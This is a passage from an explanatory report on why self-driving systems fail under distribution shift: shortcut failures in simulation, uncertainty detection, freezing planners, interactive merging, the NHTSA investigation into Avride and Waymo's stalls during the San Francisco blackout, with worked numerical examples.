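The CARLA experiments by Codevilla's team separate the effects of place and weather, at least in simulation. In the new town, unfamiliar weather made timeouts more common with 100 hours of training data and less common with 10, so the results do not support a general figure for how much bad weather reduces performance.

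### Unfamiliar objects

Changing one thing at a time helps show which changes do the most harm. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair share streets and traffic, but one contains something absent from the models' training data, such as an animal on the road or an oddly parked car. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, succeeded on 78.5 per cent of the ordinary routes and 61.1 per cent of the altered ones.

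For the four best models, a score that combines success with driving quality fell by only 7 per cent when they had to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object. It fell by 34 per cent when they had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 54 per cent when they needed a behaviour that was rare in their training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.

In one test, a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. All four models fell from near-perfect scores to zero, even TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance directly. In another test, lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the road. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle there but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, lost 70 per cent of its score.

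Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts the models had learned. In CARLA's standard road works, traffic cones stand beside the obstacle. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0. The model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane.

The same shortcut can make a car react when it should carry on. PlanT swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. SimLingo, a vision-language model, slowed for road works in the next lane. In scenes with harmless distractions like these, both models drove about 10 per cent slower on average.

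These failures occurred in a simulator with a limited stock of objects, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often they would happen on real streets. Further training also appears to reduce them. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) continues a model's training on situations that its own driving leads to, much as DAgger does. On the altered routes, the resulting model's success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. It also slowed and stopped at blocked roads, although its training had not included that exact situation.

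### What an average hides

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) show in *ControlledShifts* how much the choice of test scenes affects prediction errors. They took about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data and trained the same five prediction models several times, each time holding out a different 15 per cent for testing. One of the five was a deliberately simple model that used the car's own past track but not the map or any other road users. The table compares errors on the held-out scenes with errors on scenes like those in training.

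| Scenes kept back | Error in final position, all five models | The same, simple model only | Collision rate, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | +0.6% | +1% | −0.2% |
| Those with the most bystanders | +21% | +12% | −22% |
| Those most relevant to safety | +11% | +3% | +26% |
| Those with unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% | −5% |

With a random sample, the test scenes resemble the training scenes, and the models seem to lose almost nothing.

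The simple model's error gives a rough idea of how hard the held-out scenes are in themselves. Its error fell on the unusual layouts, which are mostly long, straight roads with few crossings. The other four models' errors rose by 8 to 37 per cent, so these roads were probably unfamiliar to them rather than difficult. The bystander result is harder to interpret because the models did not face a crowd. Navarro and colleagues deleted the bystanders from the test scenes to see whether the predictions would change.

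Position error is also a poor measure of danger. It rose least in the safety-relevant scenes, but those were the only scenes where the predicted paths came too close to other road users noticeably more often.

Rare scenes barely affect an average, even when a model fails in all of them. *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving, contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours, of situations with a frequency below 0.03 per cent. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 scenes, 30 are that rare, and a model handles all 30 along with 99 per cent of the ordinary scenes. An update raises its success rate in ordinary scenes to 99.1 per cent but makes it fail in all 30 rare ones. Its overall success rate still rises, from 99.00 to 99.07 per cent. A large fleet would meet such rare scenes often. If 0.03 per cent of rides included one, a fleet providing 500,000 rides a week would meet them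 on 150 of those rides.

One remedy is to report results separately for different kinds of scene. Feng and colleagues group scenes by manoeuvre, because most datasets consist mainly of driving straight on. They also group scenes by how badly a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's past motion predicts where it goes. Scenes where extrapolation works are easy, so a good score on them is little evidence of a model's ability.

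Another approach is to collect hard scenes, but these collections are also uneven. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 clips in which human reviewers confirmed that something unusual affected the driving. Road works make up a large share of them, and only 0.4 per cent, or about 80 clips, reached the top band of the difficulty scale.

### Can a car tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

A car that recognised an unfamiliar scene could slow down or ask a remote assistant for help. The probability that a network assigns to its output can be high even when the output is wrong, so it is not a reliable way to detect such scenes.

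Suppose a small network uses a single number x, the smoothness of the surface ahead, to judge whether the road is clear. In training, obstacles have values near 0 and open roads have values near 1, and the network learns the formula

P(clear) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6(x − 0.5).

An ordinary road with x = 1 gives z = 3 and a probability of 95 per cent. When the polished side of a lorry trailer fills the camera image, x = 2, which gives z = 9 and a probability of 99.99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but real networks have this problem. The formula does not measure how far x is from the training data, so the network assigns a higher probability to the trailer than to any road it trained on.

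A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards similar outputs on familiar scenes but not on unfamiliar ones, where their outputs tend to differ. The size of the difference serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is.

Filos and colleagues use this idea in a method called Robust Imitative Planning. Each network k in the ensemble gives every plan y a score, log q_k(y | x), which is higher the more likely the network considers it that an expert would drive that way in scene x. Leaving aside a term that keeps the car heading for its destination, the method chooses

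y* = the plan with the highest value of min_k log q_k(y | x).

That is, it finds each plan's worst score across the ensemble and picks the plan whose worst score is best. In this invented example, a car reaches its first roundabout. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: enter without slowing | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
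| B: slow down, then enter | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

Plan A scores higher on two of the three models and on average. But Robust Imitative Planning chooses plan B because its worst score, −6, is better than plan A's, −10. A plan triggers the alarm if the variance of its scores exceeds a limit set by engineers. With a limit of 5, plan A would trigger the alarm and plan B would not, so the car could continue with plan B. If the chosen plan exceeded the limit, the car would ask a human or switch to a safe fallback.

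The method works only if at least one model gives a dangerous plan a poor score. All three models learned from similar recordings, so they may make the same mistake. If model 3 had also given plan A a score of −1, the variance would have been zero and the car would have entered without slowing.

Filos and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on roads that its training town lacked. It succeeded in 42 per cent of runs at roundabouts and 88 per cent on hills, compared with 20 and 70 per cent for a similar planner that used a single model. The researchers also found that the variance four seconds before each of 50 crashes was a useful warning, whereas the single model's score was not. They acknowledge that the method does not always recover from an unfamiliar situation.

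The alarm did much worse on real recordings. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In *Shifts*, an ensemble of five models of this kind scored 52.1 per cent at telling the new cities from Moscow. Ensembles in the same study scored 80 to 84 per cent in a weather-forecasting task, so the idea can work. The researchers suggest that traffic is too unpredictable everywhere. A driver at a T-junction who has not indicated may turn either way, in Moscow as much as in Tel Aviv, and this uncertainty may mask the signal from the new city.

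*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the figure on the same data to 71.0 per cent. Its detector takes the track a vehicle has just driven and forecasts the second half from the first. Because the second half has already happened, the car can check the forecast at once. The alarm score is the gradient of the forecasting error, which measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in the network's internal values. The error itself was little better than chance as an alarm, with an AUROC of 51 per cent. In a simple highway simulator, the detector separated safe drives from those one second from a crash with an AUROC of 96 per cent or more in all three settings. On a third dataset it reached 70 to 79 per cent, but results varied from run to run, and unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes.

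De Vita and colleagues do not report the rates of missed and false alarms at a fixed threshold, but they can be estimated roughly from the AUROC by assuming that the alarm scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 71 per cent, a detector that raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of familiar scenes would miss 69 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If engineers lowered the threshold so that the detector missed only 10 per cent of unfamiliar scenes, it would raise a false alarm in 69 per cent of familiar ones. At an AUROC of 96 per cent, a detector with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would miss about 11 per cent of unfamiliar scenes.

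Even the better detector would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent means about 100 false alarms for each unfamiliar scene, so a car that stopped at every alarm would keep stopping on ordinary streets.

These figures may understate how useful detectors are, because the model may still handle a scene from a new city correctly. For safety, whether an alarm comes before a mistake matters more than whether it flags a scene as coming from Tel Aviv.

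### Do more data and larger models help?

More data helps most when it adds variety. Feng and colleagues combined datasets from 15 cities, with more than two million samples in total. A model trained on the combined data took first place in the public nuScenes ranking without any change in design. They found that how well a model trained on one dataset performs on others depends on the dataset's diversity as well as its size. This fits the finding by Codevilla's team that training on 100 hours of driving in one town sometimes caused more stalling than training on 10. But the combined dataset includes nuScenes, so the ranking does not show how well the model would perform in a city it was not trained on.

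The evidence on model size is mixed. In the test by Navarro and colleagues, error on unusual road layouts rose by 37 per cent for the smallest of the four main models, which had 1.5 million weights, but by only 8 per cent for the two largest, which had 15 and 27 million. However, the four models differ in design as well as size, the researchers trained each one only once per test, and the smallest had by far the lowest collision rate. Pretraining on large collections of images and text did not reliably help either. In *Fail2Drive*, the success rate of SimLingo, a vision-language model, fell by 31 per cent, while that of TransFuser++, which is not a vision-language model, fell by 22 per cent.

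Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) examines the effects of scale. Wang's team cites the company's research as showing that closed-loop failures fall predictably with scale, but that fall was measured on the test scenes. The result cannot show that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes is closing unless the test scenes come from a city, season or type of event that was absent from training.

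Models can improve without narrowing the gap between familiar and new cities. In *Shifts*, combining five models instead of using one cut the average error from 0.83 to 0.78 metres in Moscow and from 1.08 to 1.01 metres in the new cities. The error in the new cities was still about 30 per cent larger than in Moscow.

Collecting rare events by recording more also takes a lot of driving. If Waymo's 0.03 per cent refers to driving time, nuPlan's 1,300 hours would contain at most 23 minutes of such situations, spread over many kinds. Recording the 12 hours in Waymo's dataset would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving.

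## Why is it hard to drive among people who react to the car?

Unlike snow, other drivers react to what a self-driving car does. If a robotaxi edges towards a gap in the next lane, the driver behind the gap may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. If the robotaxi stays in its lane, that driver may do neither. The planner therefore has to predict how people would respond to each move the car could make next.

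Recordings of human driving are an imperfect guide to these responses. They show how people reacted when a human driver edged forward, and people may react differently to a car with nobody at the wheel. That would be a concept shift, because the correct forecast would change even though the movement and the traffic were the same.

The recordings are also selective, because human drivers often push into a short gap only after they see a sign that the driver behind it will make room. Suppose, using invented figures, that the other driver made room in 98 of 100 recorded merges into short gaps, but only half of all drivers would do so. A model that learned the 98 per cent success rate but not the sign would push in where a human would have held back.

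### Why a cautious robot stops altogether

The simplest planners forecast each road user's movement separately and then look for a path that avoids all of them. The forecasts stay the same whatever path the planner considers. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which such a planner rates every path through a dense crowd as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

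Part of the explanation is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. In an invented example, a person walks towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 6 metres wide. The planner's uncertainty about her sideways speed is 0.3 metres per second (one standard deviation), so after t seconds its uncertainty about her sideways position is 0.3t metres. To have about a 95 per cent chance of missing her, the robot must avoid a strip that extends two standard deviations to either side:

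width of the strip = 2 × 2 × 0.3t = 1.2t metres.

The strip widens from 1.2 metres at one second ahead, which leaves plenty of room, to 6 metres at five seconds ahead, which fills the corridor, although the person takes up about half a metre.

Researchers first tried to make the forecasts more precise. Some built better models of how individuals walk. Others kept the range of predicted positions narrow, reasoning that the robot would soon have new measurements and could plan again. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that this works in a sparse crowd but argues that uncertainty is not the root of the problem.

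In his counterexample, several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, with gaps between them that are narrower than the robot. Even with exact predictions of where each person is heading, the planner finds no way through. A human in the robot's place would keep walking, and the others would step aside. The planner cannot find this path because the opening appears only when the robot approaches. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that even perfect forecasts of each individual do not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation, although it lists growing uncertainty as one cause.

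Some planners assume that people may do anything within physical limits, such as a top speed, instead of forecasting their behaviour. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), this approach is safe as long as the limits hold, but it is known to cause freezing in dense crowds.

A planner can also keep the forecasts and accept a small risk. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the ability to keep making progress. A forecast may give some probability to a person being in many different places, so a planner that accepted no risk could hardly move. The robot in that work limited the probability of a collision to 1 per cent, but this limit is only as reliable as the model that produces the forecasts.

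### A merge in numbers

A car can get stuck in a similar way when it has to merge into a busy lane. Suppose it needs a gap of 6 seconds. The gaps average 3 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare. All the numbers in this example are invented. The share of gaps that are long enough is

P(gap ≥ 6) = e^(−6/3) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

or 13.5 per cent. The car therefore needs 1 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 7.4 gaps on average, counting the one it takes, and waits about 13 seconds. In about one merge in 18, it lets at least 20 gaps go by. If traffic gets busier and the gaps average 2 seconds, the car needs 20 gaps on average and waits about 32 seconds.

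Now suppose that half the drivers facing a short gap would yield to a nudge, in which the car moves slightly towards the lane to show that it intends to merge. The chance of merging at each gap becomes

0.135 + 0.865 × 0.5 ≈ 0.568,

and the average falls to 1 ÷ 0.568 ≈ 1.8 gaps. A planner with fixed forecasts cannot make use of this, because its forecast of the other driver is the same whether the car nudges or not.

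Nudging also carries a risk that waiting does not, because the car has to tell which drivers are yielding, and some of those who aren't may never have noticed it. If the car mistakes one in 100 non-yielding drivers for a yielding one, it will pull out in front of a non-yielding driver in about one merge in 130. Many of these mistakes would end without a crash because someone brakes, but hard braking can spread to the cars behind.

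### Forecasting the car along with everyone else

In joint prediction, the planner forecasts combinations of paths, including the car's own, instead of one path at a time. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate forecast for the robot and each person, then multiply them all by a factor ψ:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

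For each pair and each moment, ψ contains the term

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The term is close to 1 when the two are far apart. If α is close to 1, the term approaches zero as they come together, which makes any combination of paths with a collision very improbable. The robot takes the next step along its own path in the most probable combination, and the planner repeats the calculation with new measurements.

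This simplified version of the merge again uses invented numbers. The car is heading for its exit, so the forecast for the car is 90 per cent for going and 10 per cent for waiting. The separate forecast for the other driver is 70 per cent for keeping speed and 30 per cent for easing off. ψ is 0.01 if the car goes and the driver keeps speed, and 1 otherwise.

| Car | Other driver | Forecasts multiplied | After applying ψ |
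|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Keeps speed | 0.63 | 0.0063 |
| Goes | Eases off | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Waits | Keeps speed | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Waits | Eases off | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The most probable combination is now that the car goes and the driver eases off, so the car goes. A planner that forecast the driver's behavior separately from the car's would have waited, because the driver will probably keep speed.

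The example also shows how joint prediction can cause a collision. The planner relies on the driver easing off, but the calculation doesn't check whether this driver has seen the car. If the driver doesn't slow down, the estimated chance of easing off falls with each new measurement, but the car changes its plan only when that chance drops below 10 per cent, which may be too late.

Game-theoretic planning represents the other driver's choice more directly. Engineers give that driver an objective, such as getting ahead without crashing. For each plan a that the car could follow, the planner works out the response b*(a) that best serves the driver's objective. It then chooses

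a* = the plan with the highest value of U(a, b*(a)),

where U measures how good the outcome is for the car.

A driver with this objective would rather lose two seconds than crash, so the planner predicts that the driver will yield if the car pushes in. That prediction fails if the driver is looking at a phone or expects the car to back down. Suppose waiting for a long gap takes 13 seconds, and engineers treat a collision as equivalent to 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) of delay. If every failure to yield led to a collision, pushing in would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1.3 drivers in 10,000 failed to yield. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* makes the general point that accurate models of people's reactions allow efficient movement, but behaviour outside the model can invalidate the conditions that were supposed to rule out a collision.

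Simulators can hide this weakness. The reactive cars in nuPlan slow down when the gap in front becomes too short, so they tend to make room for a car that pushes in. PLUTO scored higher when Canevaro's team let nearby vehicles react, perhaps partly because the simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones.

### A trial in a crowded cafeteria

Trautman's team tested joint prediction at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. A wheeled robot, roughly the size of a human torso, had to travel 6 metres through the crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The team completed 488 runs, each steered by either one of several planners or a human remote operator. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

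| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several possible goals per person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner with separate forecasts did worse than the simpler of the two joint planners, even though it modelled in more detail where each person might be going. This suggests that modelling cooperation mattered more than forecasting individuals well. The separate-forecast planner also had trouble finding a path through the crowd, so it often avoided people by sending the robot creeping along the walls, which was dangerous because the robot could not steer precisely enough.

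A fourth planner could only drive straight ahead or stop. Trautman and colleagues tuned its risk threshold to be as aggressive as possible while remaining safe, but it never got through a crowd with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre, because it stopped and waited for people to leave. Tuning the threshold evidently could not make up for the lack of a model of how people would respond.

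Joint prediction also failed consistently at densities above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. The team tried another method, reciprocal velocity obstacles, which assumes everyone avoids collisions by the same fixed rule. With noisy tracking data, the robot did not respond to a person walking straight at it, and the team dropped the method.

These results are only indirect evidence about cars. The robot could stop from full speed in half a second, while a car moving at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time. A test operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it.

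### When people learn what the car will do

During one run in the cafeteria, the robot stopped because a man was standing in front of it, then began turning on the spot to look for a free path. He realised what it was doing and moved round with it, staying in its way. The researchers called this the "robot dance".

It was harmless there, but on a road people could gain by exploiting a car's caution. Stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver may not be paying attention. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi nearly always stops, they have less reason to wait. Other drivers may likewise learn that they can refuse to let it in. When two robotaxis meet, each may wait for the other.

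In the merge example, suppose drivers learn to recognise the car and only one in ten yields to a nudge, instead of half. The software and the road stay the same, but the car now needs an average of 4.5 gaps to merge instead of 1.8. It also meets more non-yielding drivers before each merge, so it has more chances to misjudge one. With the same error rate of one in 100, it pulls out in front of a non-yielding driver in about one merge in 30, up from one in 130.

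Engineers can respond by making the car more assertive, such as by having it nudge earlier, hold its position longer before backing down or accept a shorter gap. In the example, cutting the required gap from 6 seconds to 4 reduces the average from 7.4 gaps to 3.8, even if nobody yields. But the driver behind then has less time to react, and the right setting may change again as people get used to the car's new behaviour.

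### The Avride investigation

Avride's self-driving cars may have been too assertive in traffic. They have carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025. On 6 May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's system was driving in all 16, with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. NHTSA reviewed videos of the crashes and wrote in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that they may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

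Avride's own accounts of some crashes appear on Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes such filings. *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a crash in December 2025, when an Avride car travelling at 7 miles per hour began to change lanes and hit the rear left side of a heavy truck driving straight on in the next lane. Another filing on the site describes a crash in February 2026, when an Avride car moving left at 2 miles per hour in slow traffic hit the right rear of a passing pickup.

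These crashes could have happened because the planner predicted that the truck and the pickup would make room, or because the system misjudged where they were or how fast they were moving. The accounts do not show which.

Assertive driving relies on other road users yielding, so it does not explain all 16 crashes. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, mentions a collision with a dumpster. The one injury occurred when an Avride car hit the door of a parked truck.

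Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. The company also said its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA's document gives no mileage, so readers cannot use it to check that claim or to tell whether Avride's cars crash more often than human drivers.

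The safety monitors did not prevent the crashes, and Jones found only one account of a monitor trying to intervene. In August 2026, Avride filed a software recall covering 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that the cars could move sideways with little warning, whether or not they had signalled, which left the monitor too little time to react. A monitor who sees the indicator come on may assume that the car is waiting for a gap until it starts to move over.

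Avride attributed the defect to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This could mean that the system was wrongly confident about where another vehicle was or about what its driver would do. The company released three software updates between January and March, and the whole fleet had them by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. The updates restrict sideways movements and block a lane change when the system identifies a potential conflict. A further update, which Avride was still installing in August, warns the monitor of a possible collision. The Machine Record has no entry showing that the investigation has closed.

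Blocking lane changes this way should prevent some crashes like the one with the pickup. But in dense traffic, it could also leave a car waiting for a long gap when another driver would have let it in, as in the merge example.

It may not prevent a conflict that the lane change provokes. In May 2026, after the updates had reached the whole fleet, an Avride car in Dallas signalled left and began to change lanes as it set off from a traffic light. The driver behind also pulled left and tried to overtake it while it was moving over, according to a filing on Platform Aeronaut, which describes the Avride car as "adjacent to a collision". The lane may well have been clear when the Avride car began to change lanes.

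## Why do driverless cars stop in traffic for no visible reason?

To a bystander, a driverless car waiting for a long gap in traffic looks much like one that has lost its phone connection. Better predictions of what other drivers will do might help in the first case but not the second. We need to know why each car stopped to judge how many stalls are caused by changes in the street.

### What a stopped car may be waiting for

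Driverless cars sometimes stop because the planner finds no path that its rules allow. This may happen because a threshold is strict, like the 5 per cent limit in the left-turn example, or because forecasts of other road users' movements cover the whole street, as in the freezing robot problem. A network trained by imitation may also stay stopped because stopped cars in its recordings usually stayed stopped, which is the inertia problem. Distribution shift explains only some of these stalls, because a strict threshold can also stop a car on a familiar street.

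Even an experienced driver at the scene can't tell whether a stopped driverless car has misjudged a turn or is waiting for an answer from a member of staff. Mark Gruberg, a taxi driver, wrote the comments that the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. He recalls being stuck for many minutes in an alley behind five Waymo cars because the one in front would not make a turn, for no good reason that he could see. The alliance's members compete with robotaxis, so he is not a neutral witness.

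In that second situation, the car has found a path but needs confirmation from remote assistance before taking it. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to cross. Dark lights are presumably rare in recordings of driving, so there is some covariate shift. But a car that recognises the dark light and requests confirmation is doing what its engineers intended. How long it then blocks the junction depends on how soon somebody responds.

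A stop caused by a lost connection involves no distribution shift. Driving conditions may be ordinary, and the car stops because engineers decided that it should not keep driving without a link to the company.

A driverless car can also get stuck at the edge of its service area. Suppose police close a street near the boundary and direct traffic to the left, out of the area. A human driver follows the diversion, but a robotaxi with no room to turn round has no permitted path, because the road on the left lies outside its operational design domain. That road may still be dry, well lit and much like thousands of roads in the training data. Cities can create new boundaries at short notice, too. San Francisco sends robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages when fire crews are at work, and a car already inside such an area has to find a way out.

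Finally, two robotaxis can block each other. Suppose they meet on a street narrowed by parked cars. Because they run the same software, both wait, creep forward after the same delay, and stop again when they detect the other moving. A human driver in the same position would probably have gone first or waved the other car through. This can involve a concept shift, because a forecast that was right for a human driver is wrong for another robotaxi.

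Random delays would usually end such a standoff. Suppose each car waits for a random time between 2 and 10 seconds, and a head start of 2 seconds is enough for the other car to hold back. The chance that the two delays differ by at least 2 seconds is

(6/8)² ≈ 0.56,

so the cars would still be stuck after three attempts in only about 8 per cent of cases (0.44³). These figures are invented. A company could also settle the matter from its control centre, since both cars belong to it, but only if its systems recognise that the two are waiting for each other.

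### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the commission on 30 January that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The fleet had 1,593 stoppage events, the commission's term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car.

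Two weeks later, the city's transport agency gave its own account, also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines that account with Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
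| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
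| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and tries to park its cars or call them back | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 p.m., but the city does not explain why it had stopped, so the stop may have been unrelated to a traffic light.

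Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is compatible with 1,593 long stops, because a car that waited at a dark signal for ten minutes, received its answer and drove across may count as both a successful crossing and a stoppage event. Waymo also points out that some stops happened away from dark signals, when cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle.

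At most 829 Waymo cars made the 1,593 stops, or about two stops per car. A summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, incorrectly describes this as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". The same summary reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

The taxi drivers' alliance pointed out that Waymo had not disclosed the number of confirmation requests, the response times, or how many cars had waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo also did not say how long the average and longest stops lasted, or how long it took to retrieve the cars that could not continue. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how long a typical stop lasted.

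### How a backlog builds

Waymo's explanation is that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. An example with invented figures shows how suddenly that can happen.

Suppose 800 robotaxis are driving around a city during a power cut, and each meets a dark traffic signal every 5 minutes. Together they meet 800 ÷ 5 = 160 dark signals a minute. Twenty remote staff each answer 2 requests a minute, or 40 in total.

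If 5 per cent of the encounters lead a car to send staff a question, staff receive 8 questions a minute. They answer each one in half a minute, so about 4 cars (8 × 0.5) are standing still at any moment.

If 50 per cent of the encounters prompt a question, staff receive 80 requests a minute at first, twice as many as they can answer, and the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. It does not grow for ever, because a stopped car meets no more dark signals. With M cars still moving, the queue settles when new requests match the answers:

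0.5 × M / 5 = 40, so M = 400.

The other 400 cars are waiting. Since 40 of them leave the queue every minute, each waits 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes.

| Encounters that prompt a question | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 30 seconds |
| 20% | 16 | 30 seconds |
| 30% | 133 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 50% | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 100% | 600 | 15 minutes |

The wait hardly changes until the share reaches 25 per cent, when requests arrive as fast as they can be answered, at 40 a minute. Beyond that, the wait climbs steeply. A company whose cars had come through several small outages without delay could therefore still be close to a large failure. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, and says the rule worked well in smaller outages.

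The backlog also builds quickly. At a share of 50 per cent, about 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 345 after twenty. If a company takes an hour to react, the queue will be at more than half its eventual length for most of that hour.

Twenty staff for 800 cars is one for every 40, close to the one for every 43 in Waymo's national figures for February 2026. But staff elsewhere could presumably help with a surge in one city, which would raise the limit. Waymo also has not published how often cars asked a question at a dark signal or how long an answer took. The example shows that such a backlog is possible with this level of staffing, but it is not evidence that half the fleet was ever standing still.

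The streets also take time to clear after the service is suspended. Suppose each of the 800 cars has to pass 6 more dark signals on its way to a depot and sends staff a question at about half of them. That adds 2,400 questions to the 400 already waiting, and at 40 answers a minute, staff need at least 70 minutes to answer them all. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

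In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, observes that companies across the industry also lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests from cars when there are too many, which can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. He was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In a queue of ten cars at a junction, answering the tenth car's request does not help until the nine in front have moved.

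If the answer is out of date by the time such a car can move, the car has to ask again. If every question in the example needs two answers, the number of moving cars falls from 400 to 200. The other 600 are stuck, and each crossing that prompts a question takes 30 minutes instead of 10. Staff work as fast as before, but half of their answers are out of date before the cars can use them. Smith suggests that clearing a jam like this may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car separately.

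A photograph in the alliance's filing shows at least ten Waymo cars in a line near the Broadway Tunnel. Part of the road there has a stop sign and no traffic light, so unlit signals at that spot may not explain the line. A jam further ahead could have blocked the cars, or they could have blocked one another.

Waymo has since reduced the number of confirmation requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. In the example, cutting the share of encounters that prompt a request from 50 to 20 per cent would shrink the queue from 400 cars to 16 with the same staff. Doubling the staff to 40 instead would barely let them keep up with incoming requests.

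But the marking helps only with dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, leaning power lines or crowds in the road, and staff would have to look at each scene. Cars that request help less often also cross more junctions without it, so the company needs to be confident that they identify dark signals correctly, which it says they do in most contexts.

### Fire crews, an ambulance and a telephone queue

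The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city believes the true numbers are considerably higher, because the emergency left its staff little time to write reports.

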